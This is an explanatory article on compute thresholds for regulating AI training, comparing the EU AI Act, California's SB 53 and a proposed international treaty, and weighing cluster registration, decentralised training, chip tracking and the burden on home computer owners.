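| 10²² FLOP | Proposed treaty | Developer needs approval in advance | $19,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP | Proposed treaty | Ban on further training of existing models | $190,000 |
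| 10²⁴ FLOP | Proposed treaty | Ban on training new models | $1.9 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Safety tests, measures against risks, incident reports | $19 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | Transparency duties, incident reports | $190 million |

The EU limit covers all the compute used to train a model, so a developer can't get below it by using several data centres. The AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission can put a model below the limit in the same class if it is equally capable. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports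 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests on 24 August.

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It forbids them to make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million. That maximum is about half a per cent of the cost of renting the chips for such a run, so damage to a company's reputation may be the stronger deterrent.

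Ansari points out that the EU rules and the revoked US order both relied on compute figures from developers, without any independent technical check. The EU's new powers help, but its inspectors will still depend largely on the developers' records.

The right level for a limit is also in dispute. The EU's figure dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶. That would exempt many unremarkable models, but it could also exempt some of the strongest, since according to Kaplan, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A better approach, which LawAI (2025) recommended to California, is to use compute only as a first filter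 and then test what a model can do. The revoked US order instead varied its limit by subject, requiring developers to report runs above 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

### The proposed treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much lower limits because it aims instead to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Rahman does, and believe such AI could cause human extinction. The US and China would lead the treaty, but Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it doesn't exist.

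A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit the training code and give officials supervised access to all the training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Covenant-72B would have needed this approval. DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the ban would begin. People could keep using existing models, and officials could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

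Scher and colleagues set the ban this low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it. They also want a safety margin because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same compute.

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster would have to keep them in a registered facility open to inspection. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would submit a list of these clusters with their locations, chip types and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip.

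The figure of 16 follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed:

16 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At that speed, a cluster reaches 10²² FLOP in about a week but takes two years to reach 10²⁴. An unregistered owner could therefore carry out a small run, but a prohibited one would be very slow.

The revoked US order required reports only on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The treaty's limit is about 6,300 times lower, which makes it much harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Inspectors would need sales records, informants or a declaration from the owner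 to find a cluster of 20 H100s.

### How many gaming cards equal 16 H100s

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would cover a cluster if its speed or memory exceeded that of 16 H100s, and it measures speed in two ways. They argue that hobbyists need not worry much, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But their definition of an AI chip includes graphics chips, and gaming cards provide the same speed for less money.

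| Measure | 16 H100s | RTX 5090s needed | RTX 5070s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 15,824 trillion FLOP/s | 76 | 257 |
| Total processing performance | 253,184 | 38 | 128 |
| Memory | 1,280 GB | 40 | 107 |

On the strictest reading, the limit is 38 of the fastest gaming cards or 107 mid-range ones, far more than a normal household has. At their 2025 launch price of about $2,000 each, 38 RTX 5090s would cost about $76,000, less than a sixth of the price of the H100s. They would draw up to 22 kilowatts, about as much as a dozen ordinary American sockets can supply. A hobbyist with a single RTX 5090 would need about nine months of non-stop training to reach 10²² FLOP, even on the treaty's optimistic assumptions.

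However, the rule would affect some small organisations. An internet café with 110 gaming computers would exceed the memory limit. An animation studio, a university department or a wholesaler with a full storeroom might too, because chips in the same place count even if they are not connected. Anyone who runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own hardware would also exceed the limit, since that model takes up 1,500 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

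The treaty might affect volunteers too, because it also treats chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", however far apart they are. The machines behind Pluralis-8B had a combined peak speed of roughly 40 H100s, and their owners could hardly have moved them all into a registered facility. The definition might even cover Folding@home if read literally. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers and definitions as a draft, and this definition needs an exception for work unrelated to AI.

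### Four problems with scattered training

Both kinds of limit assume that the authorities can find a large training run and stop it. Kryś and colleagues describe four ways training spread across separate sites could undermine that assumption. Some concern companies with several data centres, and others arise only when volunteers pool their machines.

A developer might divide a run so that each part looks too small to report, much as bank customers split a large payment to avoid attention. The chips could belong to one company or to many owners, because the methods for training over slow connections work for both. The EU counts the total, so dividing a run doesn't change what the law requires, but each cloud provider sees only its own share. Kryś and colleagues think divided runs would be hard to detect unless providers share information, and they warn that customer checks and methods for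 recognising training runs aren't developing fast enough.

Capabilities could also spread more widely, mainly through volunteer projects, because a company that trains in ten places can still keep the weights to itself. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging volunteer projects by how much risk they add to what already exists. By that standard they add very little today, because anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is far stronger than any model volunteers have trained. They would matter more if companies stopped publishing strong models.

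Spreading a training run across many sites makes it harder to detect, but much less so when a company does it. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that training across several data centres challenges compute limits. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that such fears were overstated, because only about a dozen companies owned enough data centres for a frontier model. A government could follow these companies' chip purchases, and connecting the sites would require large, visible cable works. Projects that recruit volunteers are also easy to find, because they advertise. A group that owns many small sites and wants to stay hidden is harder to detect.

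The lack of a single off switch is a problem only when volunteers supply the computers. A government can order a company to stop training at all its sites, but nobody could carry out such an order across a true peer-to-peer network. No project is fully peer-to-peer so far. Kryś and colleagues add that people could also run a finished model on such a network. Serving very large numbers of users would still take specialised chips in data centres, where the authorities could intervene.

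Strict limits would also reduce a possible benefit of decentralised training. Kryś and colleagues think it may have an advantage with private data, because a model could learn from car sensors or personal conversations without the owners handing over their data. The treaty's requirement of access to all training data would remove much of that advantage for any run above 10²² FLOP.

### Memory limits, records and informants

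Rahman concludes that limits on cluster size may not be enough on their own to enforce limits on training. The countermeasures Rahman recommends work best in combination. The table gives Rahman's ratings, which are judgements rather than test results.

| Countermeasure | Effect on private groups | Effect on governments | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
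| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

A limit on memory is useful because chips of equal speed can hold models of very different sizes. With less memory at each site, a developer has to train a smaller model or split it among more sites, which costs more and involves more people. Rahman criticised the treaty for counting only speed and proposed a memory limit of 1,280 GB, which the treaty now includes. But Rahman would count only high-bandwidth memory, the kind in data-centre chips, while the treaty refers to "accelerator memory" in general. Rahman's version is better for small businesses because the memory in gaming cards wouldn't count.

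Chip tracking is particularly useful against training scattered across many locations, which is less efficient and therefore needs more chips. A registry that covers most of the world's chips makes it difficult to collect enough unregistered ones. It is weakest for existing chips, because many older ones have no mechanism for verifying their location.

Financial records could reveal an operation even if each of its sites looked harmless. One cluster at the treaty's limit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a large run needs many times more, plus buildings and staff. These purchases leave invoices, loans and customs declarations, which investigators can compare with the chips an organisation has declared. Banks already look for split payments in much the same way. A government could hide its own project far more easily than a company could, because it controls the auditors.

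Whistleblowers become more useful as an operation grows. An operation with hundreds of sites needs many people to buy, install and repair its machines, and any of them could report it. Rahman proposes a whistleblower programme for unauthorised training runs, modelled on the US financial regulator's, which protects informants from retaliation and pays them 10 to 30 per cent of any resulting penalty. By May 2026 the Senate had passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. A programme for training runs would need no new hardware and could start immediately, but it would rarely reach an engineer on a secret project run by a foreign government.

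To follow up on tips, Rahman also recommends short-notice inspections like those the US and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear sites 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. But Rahman rejects limits on internet speed, which would hurt millions of uninvolved households.

### Whether the rules can spare home computers

Many readers of such proposals worry more about their own computers than about data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, answers critics of Plan A, the proposed international pause. The plan would require chip factories, their customers and data centres to register and accept inspections, but nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop.

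Alexander compares this with US rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which burden factories and pharmacies without creating a police state. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because pharmacies also record each sale to a patient in a database that doctors can read. Plan A, as he describes it, is milder because it wouldn't record who buys a laptop.

His better argument is that training a frontier model would take too many home devices to keep secret. He cites Plan A's estimate that one model would need 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, or 400 to 800 million if there are about 8 billion. The earlier estimate for a botnet was lower, at 80 million gaming computers for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but these are much faster than the average phone, and 80 million is still far too many for a secret project. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten found that renting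 out an RTX 4070 for AI training would earn a few dollars a month, barely more than the cost of the electricity. The AI industry has little demand for such machines, so there is little reason to regulate them.

This could change as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years. By the same botnet calculation, that would require about 350,000 gaming computers instead of 80 million, if their limited memory were no obstacle. The number of computers falls faster than the compute because training is more efficient with fewer machines.

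The treaty's limit would come under the same pressure. It equals 38 RTX 5090s, so one such card could do the work of 38 today after

log 38 / log 3 ≈ 3.3 years

To keep the same level of control, inspectors would then have to register individual gaming cards. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. They propose restricting research into better algorithms instead, which would protect the privacy of computer owners but reduce researchers' freedom.

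Another commenter on the blog, who has used a home computer built from old server parts since 2016, feared having to register it or give it up. This commenter could accept a rule only if it exempted anything that runs on a normal 120-volt socket and its limit rose as technology improved. The treaty easily meets the first condition, since a socket can power only about three RTX 5090s. It fails the second because its drafters would consider lowering the limit to 8 H100-equivalents but have no plan to raise it.

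Scher and colleagues say that owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. They don't consider this very burdensome, because cloud customers already work that way. For an animation studio with 40 cards, it would mean hosting fees, dependence on another company and slower access to its own machines.

To address the growth of home computing, Plan A instead suggests that governments might tax or cap the production of consumer chips, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI, if production were heading for about twice its present level. Alexander expects this in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Several commenters doubted that such a redesign is possible, because graphics and AI both consist largely of multiplications and additions. Others replied that a chip only has to be bad enough at AI to make training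 impractical.

Experience so far supports the doubters. NVIDIA designed the RTX 5090 D to stay 1 per cent below an export limit, as one commenter expected chip makers to do. In 2021 the company also added locks to some gaming cards to slow cryptocurrency mining, but miners got round them within about 15 months. A lock against AI training would have to last much longer and would probably also block some legitimate work.

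A lock would also be easier to misuse than a register. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* warns of "function creep", in which a government extends a tool beyond its original purpose, as when police first use facial recognition to find missing children and later use it for mass surveillance. A government with locks in every chip might need only a new instruction to stop a computation it disliked, while one with a list of large clusters would still have to send someone. Governments that want to reassure home users should therefore begin with registers of large clusters and keep remote locks out of consumer chips.

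### Whether governing compute means governing all computing

*Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) argues that AI is part of a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software, not a separate thing that governments can regulate. Mueller's *It's just distributed computing* uses three case studies to argue that the policy concerns raised by machine learning have been present since the rise of the internet. It concludes that no clear line separates governing AI from governing the whole digital economy, and that many proposals are either unworkable or "entail extraordinary centralizations of power".

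The arithmetic for gaming cards supports part of this view. The same chips render games and train models, and a definition broad enough to cover AI clusters also covers an internet café. But a law can work without a natural boundary. One of Alexander's commenters cited US food inspectors, who accept an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four. Another objected that nobody gains by adding hairs, whereas a chip maker can earn a lot by staying just below a limit. Regulators would have to revise their limits regularly, but that would be a much smaller task than controlling all computing.

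How far Mueller is right depends on what a rule is meant to prevent. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP occupies about 43,000 H100s for three months. A government that only wants to know about such runs need only monitor sites with thousands of chips, and can ignore every home and nearly every business. Stopping people from misusing models they have already downloaded would require looking inside private computers. The proposed treaty falls between the two, leaving households alone but requiring small clusters to be registered and restricting what researchers may study. By the proposal's own estimate, the research restrictions would affect thousands or tens of thousands of people.
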